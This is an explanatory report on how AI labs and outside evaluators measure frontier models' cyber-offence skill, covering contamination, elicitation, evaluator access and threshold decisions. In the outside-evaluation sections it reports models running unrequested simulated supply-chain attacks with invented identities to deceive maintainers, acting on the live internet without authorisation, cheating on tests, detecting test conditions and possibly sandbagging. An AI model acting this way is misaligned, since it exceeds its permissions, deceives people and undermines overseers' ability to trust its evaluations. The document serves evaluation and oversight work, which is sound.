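Anthropic's newest headline result comes from its CVE Rediscovery benchmark, which contains 1,829 published flaws and is much larger than any test in the Astra card. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. At that size, the sampling error is about one and a half percentage points for each model, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

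It is less clear whether the benchmark represents the model's overall cyber skill. Anthropic called Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for finding vulnerabilities, but added in a footnote that the model was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A reader who saw only the headline benchmark would probably overestimate the gap between the two models.

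Anthropic has also published the number of attempts behind some of its scores. It ran 35 of the 40 public CTF challenges in the Cybench benchmark because of technical constraints, according to *Cybench*. Mythos Preview attempted each one ten times, compared with 30 for earlier models, and succeeded every time. Those 350 successes are enough to establish that the model had mastered these challenges, so the smaller number of attempts mattered little. However, the test could no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, which also scored 100%.

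Test results also depend on the computing budget, because a model usually does better with more time to reason. OpenAI charts ExploitGym results against the amount of text each model produced, so readers can compare models at similar effort. It also reports that Astra needed about a quarter as much output as GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview tests at the default effort setting, according to *Section 3*, the cyber part of the same online summary. Results at that setting show what a typical user might get, but a determined attacker would choose the highest setting.

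Readers also need to know whether the model's safeguards were on. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card, for each of four cyber tests, that it turned them off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results for Astra with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders more help with security work than ordinary users get. But a model can still refuse a task when external filters are off, and if the test counts the refusal as a failure, it looks like a lack of skill.

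In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises one score from 63% to 90%. The company describes no such adjustment for its cyber tests, although refusals may have affected them too. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, about six points higher than Astra. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most cyber tasks even when it counted only those that Astra hadn't refused, which implies that Astra refused some. The six-point gap could therefore reflect both extra security training and fewer refusals. If OpenAI separated the two effects, readers would have a rare public measurement of what security training adds to a leading model.

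OpenAI also gives a human baseline in its biology section but not in its cyber section. In one biology test, 12 experts with doctorates answered the same questions as Astra, and OpenAI gives the score that the top fifth of them reached. For the cyber tests, OpenAI reports that Astra needed 41 hours to attack the browser, but not how long a skilled team would need or whether a less skilled team could do it at all. This makes it hard to estimate how much the model would help either team.

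Google has at times reported less about its tests than Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentioned a test without giving its result, with Anthropic's 150 pages for Opus 4.5. He also found a few withheld results in Anthropic's card. His criticism concerned safety testing in general, but missing cyber scores would make it even harder to check Google's cyber threshold, which is based on added expected harm.

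### From scores to a threshold decision

No published score automatically makes a model Critical under OpenAI's framework. In the Astra card, OpenAI presents the results and then says it believes the model meets the threshold. Readers can check that conclusion only by comparing the evidence with the framework's wording. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions, and OpenAI's explanation matches the one about developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human intervention.

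The evidence for zero-days is strong, since Astra found them in the browser, the operating system, V8 and the Sandbox Bench software. The evidence that it worked without human intervention is nearly as strong. The experts told Astra to repeat the browser attack on the correct version, but that fixed a mistake in the test more than it helped the model. Under a very strict reading of the definition, this instruction could still count as human intervention.

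"Many hardened systems" is harder to establish from two detailed trials. OpenAI describes both targets as hardened, but Irregular saw no successful attack on the targets it classed as fully hardened. The two companies may use the word differently, but neither defines it precisely enough for readers to tell. OpenAI was cautious in applying the label, since doing so committed it to stronger safeguards. The same vagueness would be more worrying if a lab used it to argue that a model fell just short.

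OpenAI is more explicit in biology. It uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached the Critical level, and publishes an indicative threshold for each. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package. The threshold is 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528. Astra also fell short on the other three, and OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical in biology. Readers can follow that reasoning and object to any threshold they think is too high.

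Setting numerical thresholds still involves judgement. OpenAI based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. A threshold's usefulness also depends on the quality of the test. OpenAI has retired another biology test partly because some interim versions of its models inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one correct answer. Even so, publishing a threshold in advance would make it harder for a lab to change it after seeing a result.

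Outsiders can only roughly infer OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability from how it has classified particular models. OpenAI classified Astra, which had ten successes on Sandbox Bench, as Critical, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one. Readers could not determine from the framework how to classify a model with five.

OpenAI's next decisions were easier. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. Astra achieved code execution in 53.5% of attempts on the recent V8 flaws and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for a model already rated Critical. The card also separates the cyber tests that informed the Critical assessment from those included only for information, so readers who disagree can at least see which results to examine.

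Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the company mostly ranks new models against earlier ones. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic places the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5, and gives it nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic concludes in the Mythos 5.1 card that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Ranking avoids arguments about words such as "many", but it doesn't define how much skill would be too much to release. It also requires tests that can still distinguish between the models, which Cybench no longer could.

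## Why a cyber test score is hard to read without the training record

OpenAI warns that Astra's cyber results may be too high or too low. It believes that exposure to old software flaws may have inflated the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, but it also describes its capability tests in general as a lower bound on what the model could do. Both errors can affect the same score, and readers can't estimate either one well without facts about training that OpenAI hasn't published.

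### Solving from memory

OpenAI illustrates the first warning with one ExploitBench task, which gave Astra the description and fix for a known V8 flaw. Astra failed to turn that flaw into a working attack, but then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the target. The attempt evidently earned credit, since OpenAI presents it as an example of score inflation.

If a model remembers a known browser flaw from its training data, that memory would help a real attacker whose target runs an outdated browser, but not one whose target keeps their software fully updated. Contamination therefore distorts an estimate of zero-day skill more than an estimate of the danger to people who install updates late.

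A simple formula shows how much contamination can hide. Let *c* be the share of test items that a model solves from memory, and *g* its success rate on items it hasn't seen. If memory never fails, the score is

S = c + (1 − c)g.

A model that has memorised half of a test's items and solves 80% of the rest would score 90% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9). So would a model that has memorised 80% of the items and solves half of the rest (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). On new problems, the first model would succeed 80% of the time and the second only 50%.

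Even a perfect score can be weak evidence of skill. The model must have solved every unseen item, but there may have been very few of them. If Astra remembered 37 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, only four would test its skill, and a model with a 50% chance of solving each would solve all four about 6% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation adds less to scores than one might fear. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) includes a defence against simple copying. Its grader runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, so an attack that depends on a fixed address fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 such submissions, and none earned credit. The models mostly seemed to recall general techniques, as a human specialist would. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an attack by a route that Lee and another specialist had privately rejected as too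 complex, so it is unlikely to have copied a published solution. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

*CheckerBench* (2026) measured the effect of recognition more directly. It gave models the defensive task of writing programs that detect known types of flaw, and compared results on code with its original names and code with the names disguised. With the names disguised, Claude Opus 4.8 recalled the exact flaw in 1% of tasks, down from 10%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recall fell from 8% to 1% and the success rate fell by two points.

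A model can fail a test item even when it has part of the answer. The agents in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had to exploit known flaws in kernels, the core programs of operating systems. They succeeded in 7.5% of 495 attempts without a working demonstration of the flaw and in 22.8% with one. Remembering a published demonstration could therefore help a model a lot, but *c* is probably still well below the share of test items with public write-ups, because most attempts failed even when the researchers supplied a demonstration. A stronger model might make better use of the same memory.

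Practice on the test tasks is another source of contamination. Lee and Brumley published their test environments, designed them for both reinforcement learning and testing, and did not reserve any of the flaws for testing alone. If a lab trained a model on those tasks, a high score would partly reflect practice on the same 41 flaws. Outsiders would need the lab's list of training environments to know whether that had happened.

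### Comparing older and newer flaws

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they compare dates. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for authorised attacks that look for weaknesses, separated flaws published before each model's knowledge cutoff from later or unpublished ones. If the two groups are equally hard, the success rate on the second group gives *g*, and the formula rearranges to c = (S − g)/(1 − g).

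*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to an agent that had to trigger known flaws in the Linux kernel. At medium reasoning effort, the agent triggered 48.3% of the flaws from before the cutoff and 45.2% of those from after it. At a higher setting, it triggered 58.6% and 52.4%. Those results would put *c* at about 6% for medium effort and 13% for the higher setting. However, the percentages imply groups of only about 58 and 42 flaws, so the data are also compatible with a true gap of 20 points at the higher setting.

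Similar scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't prove that a test is uncontaminated either. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on maths and physics questions spanning 26 months, found no drop after the cutoff, and questioned how much such comparisons reveal about contamination. Cyber tests may behave differently, but this comparison needs the same caution there.

Public benchmarks also have fewer recent flaws to test as newer models arrive. *CyberGym* (2025) contained 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's cutoff. In CheckerBench, only three of the 300 tasks involved flaws published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The kernel researchers had three distinct flaws from after their models' cutoffs, too few for a meaningful success rate. They couldn't classify the tasks for one model because they found no primary source for its cutoff.

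*JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Java programs, recommends reporting two scores, one for all items and one for those published after the model's cutoff. OpenAI comes close to this by reporting results on both ExploitBench and its own set of newer V8 flaws.

| Model | ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
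| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

Only ExploitBench gives partial credit, which can make the drops look like severe contamination. A model could earn nine of the test's 16 progress flags, or 56%, without getting past V8's internal sandbox. Luna could therefore have scored 43.4% without a single working attack, so its zero on the newer flaws isn't evidence that it had memorised the older ones.

The newer test may also be harder. OpenAI explains in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had to attack official Chrome releases as well as V8, and that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to take control. The post also gives Astra's score as 39.0% rather than the card's 31.5%, and doesn't explain the difference.

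Still, Astra probably had some advantage on the older flaws. If they were as hard as the newer ones and Astra remembered none of them, a success rate of 31.5% per attempt would give it at most an 85% chance of solving each flaw within five attempts, and about a 0.1% chance of solving all 41. At 39.0% per attempt, the chance of solving all 41 would be at most about 3%. Either memory or easier tasks could explain the advantage.

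### Was the newer test clean?

OpenAI says it built the newer test from flaws disclosed "after Astra's knowledge cutoff". Its technical page for developers, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that cutoff as 30 April 2026, but its European form gives a latest data collection date more than three months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Astra's knowledge cutoff |
| May | Approximate end of collection by OpenAI's web crawler |
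| June to August | Disclosure of the 20 flaws in the newer test |
| 6 August | Latest date given for collecting training data |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces results from several days of evaluating Astra |
| 3 September | Release |

Both statements can be true, because a lab can add material in later stages of training without moving the knowledge cutoff. The form gives no separate dates for user sessions, synthetic data or commissioned examples, and OpenAI might have collected any of these in July. Data from July might also be irrelevant to cyber-offence, since an example of good spreadsheet work would teach Astra nothing about browser flaws.

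OpenAI also doesn't state on the form how much data it collected after April, only that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August. The form covers later releases of the model too, so some of the newest data may not have gone into the version OpenAI tested. On 7 August, OpenAI described evaluations from the previous few days, so testing and data collection happened very close together.

Information about the test flaws could have reached the model in several ways. A programmer might have discussed one of the repairs in a session that OpenAI later used for training. OpenAI might have built reinforcement learning tasks from recent changes to V8. A repair might also have been published before the flaw was disclosed, so a flaw disclosed in June could have left traces in a web crawl that ended in May. CheckerBench raises this possibility about its own tasks.

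To confirm that the test was clean, an outsider would need to know:

- what OpenAI means by "knowledge cutoff", and the latest date of each type of training data
- when each flaw's description and repair first became public
- which version of Astra OpenAI tested, and what data that version had received
- whether OpenAI searched the later data for the 20 flaws and their repairs, and what it found
- whether any reinforcement learning tasks used the same flaws or the code around them
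- whether the model could look up the flaws online during the test.

The test was probably mostly free of leaks from the training data. Any leaks would have to come from a fairly small amount of late data and cover these particular flaws, and Astra still failed in most of its attempts. The two zero-days it found can't have come from public reports. But OpenAI could give outsiders a better reason for confidence by searching the late data for the 20 known flaws, which should be feasible, and publishing the result without releasing any of the data.

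### How far a score can fall short

OpenAI also warns that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities its tests missed. How much these methods improve performance varies widely.

| What changed | Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders during the task | GPT-5.5, ExploitBench flaws taken beyond a crash | 13 of 41 | 22 of 41 |
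| Reminders during the task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same measure | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| OpenAI's Codex software instead of a plain set-up | GPT-5.5, same measure | 13 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Higher reasoning effort | Patch-to-PoC agent, newer kernel flaws | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Fewer limits on the length of a run | GPT-5.6 Sol, V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Lee and Brumley tested models with reminders to submit their work, to focus as time ran out, or to continue if they stopped early. The reminders improved GPT-5.5's results but worsened Gemini 3.1 Pro's, partly because technical failures that ended Gemini's runs became about three times as common. The researchers therefore report results with reminders separately. A tester who tried only one set-up could badly underestimate a model that works better in another.

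Better tools didn't close the gap between models. With Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw, up from none. Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws in the plain set-up and on 16 with reminders.

Allowing longer runs sometimes raises a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer V8 flaws doubled when runs could continue past the original test's limit of 300 turns, which OpenAI says real customers wouldn't face. But OpenAI found that removing a six-hour limit from ExploitGym made little difference to Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. The public models that Lee and Brumley tested often failed well before their turn limit, which suggests that they lacked a necessary skill rather than time.

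Which model looks stronger can even depend on the budget. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced similar amounts of text, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score (30.3% against 22.1%) by producing much more. The comparison at similar lengths would matter more to a defender worried about cheap, widespread attacks, while the maximum scores would matter more if the concern were a wealthy attacker.

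Fine-tuning nearly doubled OpenAegis's CyberGym score, but only those able to train a model can get such gains. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for Astra, so an outsider would have to steal the model's weights before fine-tuning it. OpenAI itself can train Astra further, as it did to make GPT-6 Cyber.

Removing refusals can also raise scores, and the best figures on this come from biology. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra's scores on four biology tests rose by 4 to 27 percentage points. OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version, which is much less likely to refuse, on three prediction tests. Two scores improved slightly and one fell from 0.40 to 0.35, though those tests may have prompted few refusals anyway.

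A model can also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so covertly.

Training records could help outsiders judge how much of a model's ability a test had missed. A list of the tools the model used in training would show whether testers had given it a similar set-up. If its success rate on security tasks near the end of reinforcement learning was much higher than its score on similar test tasks, the testers would have reason to suspect weak elicitation, although the model might also have learned its training tasks too narrowly.

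### What fresh private tests can settle

If a test uses unpublished material, outsiders can largely rule out memorised answers without seeing the training data. SRE-Bench uses privately written programs, and Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks on a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the programs stayed private, memory of public solutions can't explain that improvement. The same applies to nearly all of Sandbox Bench, because the software's maintainers didn't know about the flaws it uses.

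A lab can keep a test private and still train its model on similar tasks. OpenAI modelled Sandbox Bench on software from its own internal systems. If it also trained Astra in environments that ran such software, the model could have become familiar with the software without seeing the flaws used in the test. The score would still reflect a real skill, but that skill might not carry over to other software. A test written and held by an outside organisation reduces this risk, but readers would still need the training record to judge how closely its tasks resemble those the model practised on.

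A test built from new flaws also becomes harder to interpret over time, because later models may have trained on those flaws. The V8 flaws from June to August 2026 were new when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, but they had been public for months when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported that the score rose from 31.5% to 53.5%. Readers need to know what later data went into GPT-6.2 before they can treat the whole rise as a gain in skill.

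A low score on a private test can be just as ambiguous. In OpenAI's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench, which uses public flaws, but 12.5% on the private SRE-Bench. Memory of the public flaws could have raised the ExploitBench score, and partial credit certainly could have. Refusals, an unsuitable set-up or weakness at reverse engineering could have lowered the SRE-Bench score. Anthropic's training data would help outsiders judge whether the model remembered the flaws, but finding out how capable it is would require further tests with refusals removed and several set-ups.

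Even a clean score leaves open whether a skill came from security exercises, general programming practice or a larger model.

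## What outside evaluators are given and what they have found

Outside evaluators have largely confirmed what the labs report about their models' hacking skill, and in one important case they found misconduct by a model that the lab's own test had missed. But the evaluators who tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra for cyber risk don't report seeing the training data or the rewards. They can describe how skilled a model is and how it behaves, but they can't trace either back to its training.

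### Levels of access

An evaluator's findings depend on what the lab provides. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately. They wanted a common scale because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

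An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts to the model and reads its replies. The lab may also provide the model's chain of thought, a helpful-only version, versions saved during training, and permission to turn off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal states.

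Deeper access helps evaluators most in detecting rare behaviour and hidden abilities. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of runs, a black-box evaluator needs about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Log-probabilities can give a more precise estimate from fewer runs, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels, called AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

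| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with the additions above | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method | Internal states, custom fine-tuning objectives, direct access to classifiers |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, subjects covered in fine-tuning | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the lab selected and filtered them |
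| The lab's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL2 includes no more training data than AL1 because Charnock and colleagues based it on the best existing practice, and no leading company appeared to have gone further. They describe an intermediate step, in which a lab would disclose what share of its data was dual-use and how much of that got past its filters. They think labs could manage the security risks of this disclosure. AL2 therefore reflects what evaluators have been able to get, which may be less than they need.

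The scale also has no entry for RL environments, rewards or penalties. A lab could provide every training-data item in the table without disclosing the size of its penalty for cheating or how often it detected violations. Those two figures help determine whether training favoured honest work, so their omission is serious for anyone judging the risk of unauthorised action.

The saved versions at AL1 could partly make up for this, because an evaluator could test them to find when in training the cyber skill rose. To explain a jump, the evaluator would still need to know what the lab changed at that point, but a dated list of training stages might be enough.

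### What evaluators have received

Outside evaluators had uneven access to Astra. OpenAI describes the arrangements for several groups in the system card, including two that didn't test cyber skill.

| Evaluator and subject | Model access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, attacks nobody requested | Raw chain of thought, in simulated environments | None given |
| AISI, how easily others can monitor the model | Raw chain of thought | "Limited"; tests on long tasks not completed |
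| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with chain of thought for two days | Three days |
| SecureBio, biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, classifiers off | None given |

AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent research organisations. SecureBio's model access was close to the full AL1 list, but Apollo had only three days, far short of AL1's twenty. Apollo found little misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, however, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware of being tested. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed that awareness in 50.6% of samples.

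Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given outside evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that extra information is less useful to an evaluator with no time to study it. A lab that handed over a detailed training record three days before release would raise its nominal access level without improving the evaluation much.

AISI usually runs its cyber tests on a less restricted model than the public can use. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's statement that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers". According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither Claude Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested in July 2026. The tests are therefore informative about capability and propensity,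 but don't measure how much harm a hostile customer could do with the safeguards on.

Evaluators have received fuller information about safeguards than about training. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), details of how their safeguards were built, the safeguards' known weaknesses and their classifiers' scores. They found no comparable disclosure of training data. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones. Such an assurance is useful, but it doesn't let METR check the internal findings itself.

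One of AISI's caveats suggests that it couldn't check Astra's training data. AISI measured how difficult a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra's result was equivalent to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. An evaluator who could search the training data for the test problems could probably have resolved the doubt. Charnock and colleagues include such controlled searches in their fullest level of disclosure, and they would be just as useful for checking whether a model had seen particular software flaws.

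Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public accounts, so they may have missed information that some evaluators received in confidence. Readers still can't tell which published findings drew on any such information.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the first of which was a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

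The second test was "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step break-in at a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability, since a true success rate from about 7% to 65% would fit the result. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts partial progress in the seven failed attempts.

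AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get better results. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

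This broadly supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance. It also adds evidence about long operations, whereas Anthropic's most striking results came from exploiting individual programs.

AISI's first post also reported that Mythos Preview couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that AISI later reported that the version Anthropic released to selected partners in April completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

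Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the released one. The early version's cyber ability was very close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people who saw little difference between the two models weren't necessarily wrong. An outside evaluation can be accurate about the version tested and still underestimate the released one. Readers need to know exactly which version the evaluator tested and what training, if any, the lab did after the evaluator received it.

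Later AISI work gives two more reasons to be cautious about cyber scores. In its list of posts, AISI reports that raising the computing limit changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be moving. It also reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can make a model look better at the intended skill than it is.

As of mid-November 2026, the list included no separate evaluation of the cyber capability of Claude Opus 5 or Astra. AISI's published findings on Astra cover how it behaves and how easily others can monitor it. Outside measurements of Astra's hacking skill come mainly from Irregular.

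### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and gives the model a goal that testers can verify. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, while others can be solved by using a known one in a realistic set-up.

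CyScenarioBench tests whole operations with many stages, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
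| Atomic, attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as its predecessor. Memory of published flaws probably explains little of the increase, because Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular doesn't say how many of the 86 successes depended on a zero-day, so the total doesn't separately measure Astra's ability to find and exploit them.

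Irregular assigned the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and the predictions don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Their failure on the Elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only seven, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

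Irregular describes three of the flaws in general terms. One let an attacker with network access run commands on a widely used database server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. The third was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox for that test. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

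Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's browser trial, Astra's attack did succeed. The choice of targets could explain the different results, but so could the amount of effort, since OpenAI let Astra work for 41 hours with subagents. Irregular's result therefore offers little reassurance about what a wealthy attacker could achieve with the same model.

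Astra became much better at breaking in but hardly any better at Irregular's evasion tasks, a difference that the labs' headline results leave out. If those tasks resemble real defences, Astra's extra skill would be most dangerous on systems that nobody monitors closely.

Irregular's tests also make it possible to compare labs, which is hard to do from their system cards. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that CyScenarioBench scores from different labs were comparable. Mythos 5 had completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had completed none. If the test hasn't changed since then, Astra's 59% put it well ahead of them all on long operations. However, the test has only ten scenarios, so a model's score could change a lot if it happened to suit one or two of them.

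### CAISI and open-weight models

CAISI and AISI have worked together on open-weight models as well as on closed models' safeguards. In July 2026, they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed US models in cyber capability. In a separate study, AISI found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

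These comparisons also matter for the misuse of closed models. If an open-weight model reaches the same skill within several months, restricting access to the closed model only delays the danger. The delay may be shorter for an attacker who can fine-tune the open-weight model on security examples.

Access to a model does not necessarily bring knowledge of its training. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open-weight model's internal states and fine-tune it, which is most of the model access at AL3, but an evaluator may know no more about its training data than about Astra's.

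### Why the figures for Astra's simulated attacks differ

AISI's most important finding about Astra is that it sometimes attempted supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested. In such an attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other people install. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the challenge, invented identities to deceive its developers, and made legitimate contributions first to gain their trust.

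Several percentages from this work have circulated, and they measure different things. The system card, which OpenAI published on 3 September, contains these:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12.0% (60 of 499) | Runs with this behaviour when the instructions didn't mention internet use |
| 0.4% (2 of 500) | Runs with this behaviour when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly |
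| 100% | How often Astra considered the limits of its task, in a subset of runs more likely to lead to violations |
| 81% | How often Astra tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions |
| 27% | How often Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages |

Later that month, The Next Web reported higher figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), with Astra completing an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The article followed a post AISI published on 28 September. Combining the two attack rates in the card gives 62 attacks in 999 runs, or 6.2%, so the 29.2% can't be their average. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure probably comes from a different set of runs or a different way of counting them. The rise from 12.0% to 29.2% is therefore not evidence that the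 model changed.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters more than the exact rate. AISI says in the summary of its post that Astra carries out this kind of activity more often than previous OpenAI models did. But in OpenAI's own decoy test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the decoy and Astra never did. Astra's training may have covered situations more like the decoy test than like AISI's simulation. An outsider would need a list of the training environments to check this and so learn how far OpenAI's result applies to new situations.

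Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI did not yet know how much this affected the results, but noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

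AISI had already seen unrequested attacks outside a simulation, in a July cyber evaluation where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The later simulation supports that explanation, since more explicit instructions reduced Astra's rate about thirtyfold. But they didn't reduce it to zero, and an operator can't always anticipate which actions to rule out.

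AISI also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research without prompting, and found none. Its results cover a few kinds of misconduct, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another.

### Working from public documents

Researchers without special access can still compare what the labs publish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aimed to judge the quality of the reporting without testing the models.

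Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large amounts of computing or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It considered Anthropic better than both at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination, but found that the company had stopped publishing some details about contaminated training data.

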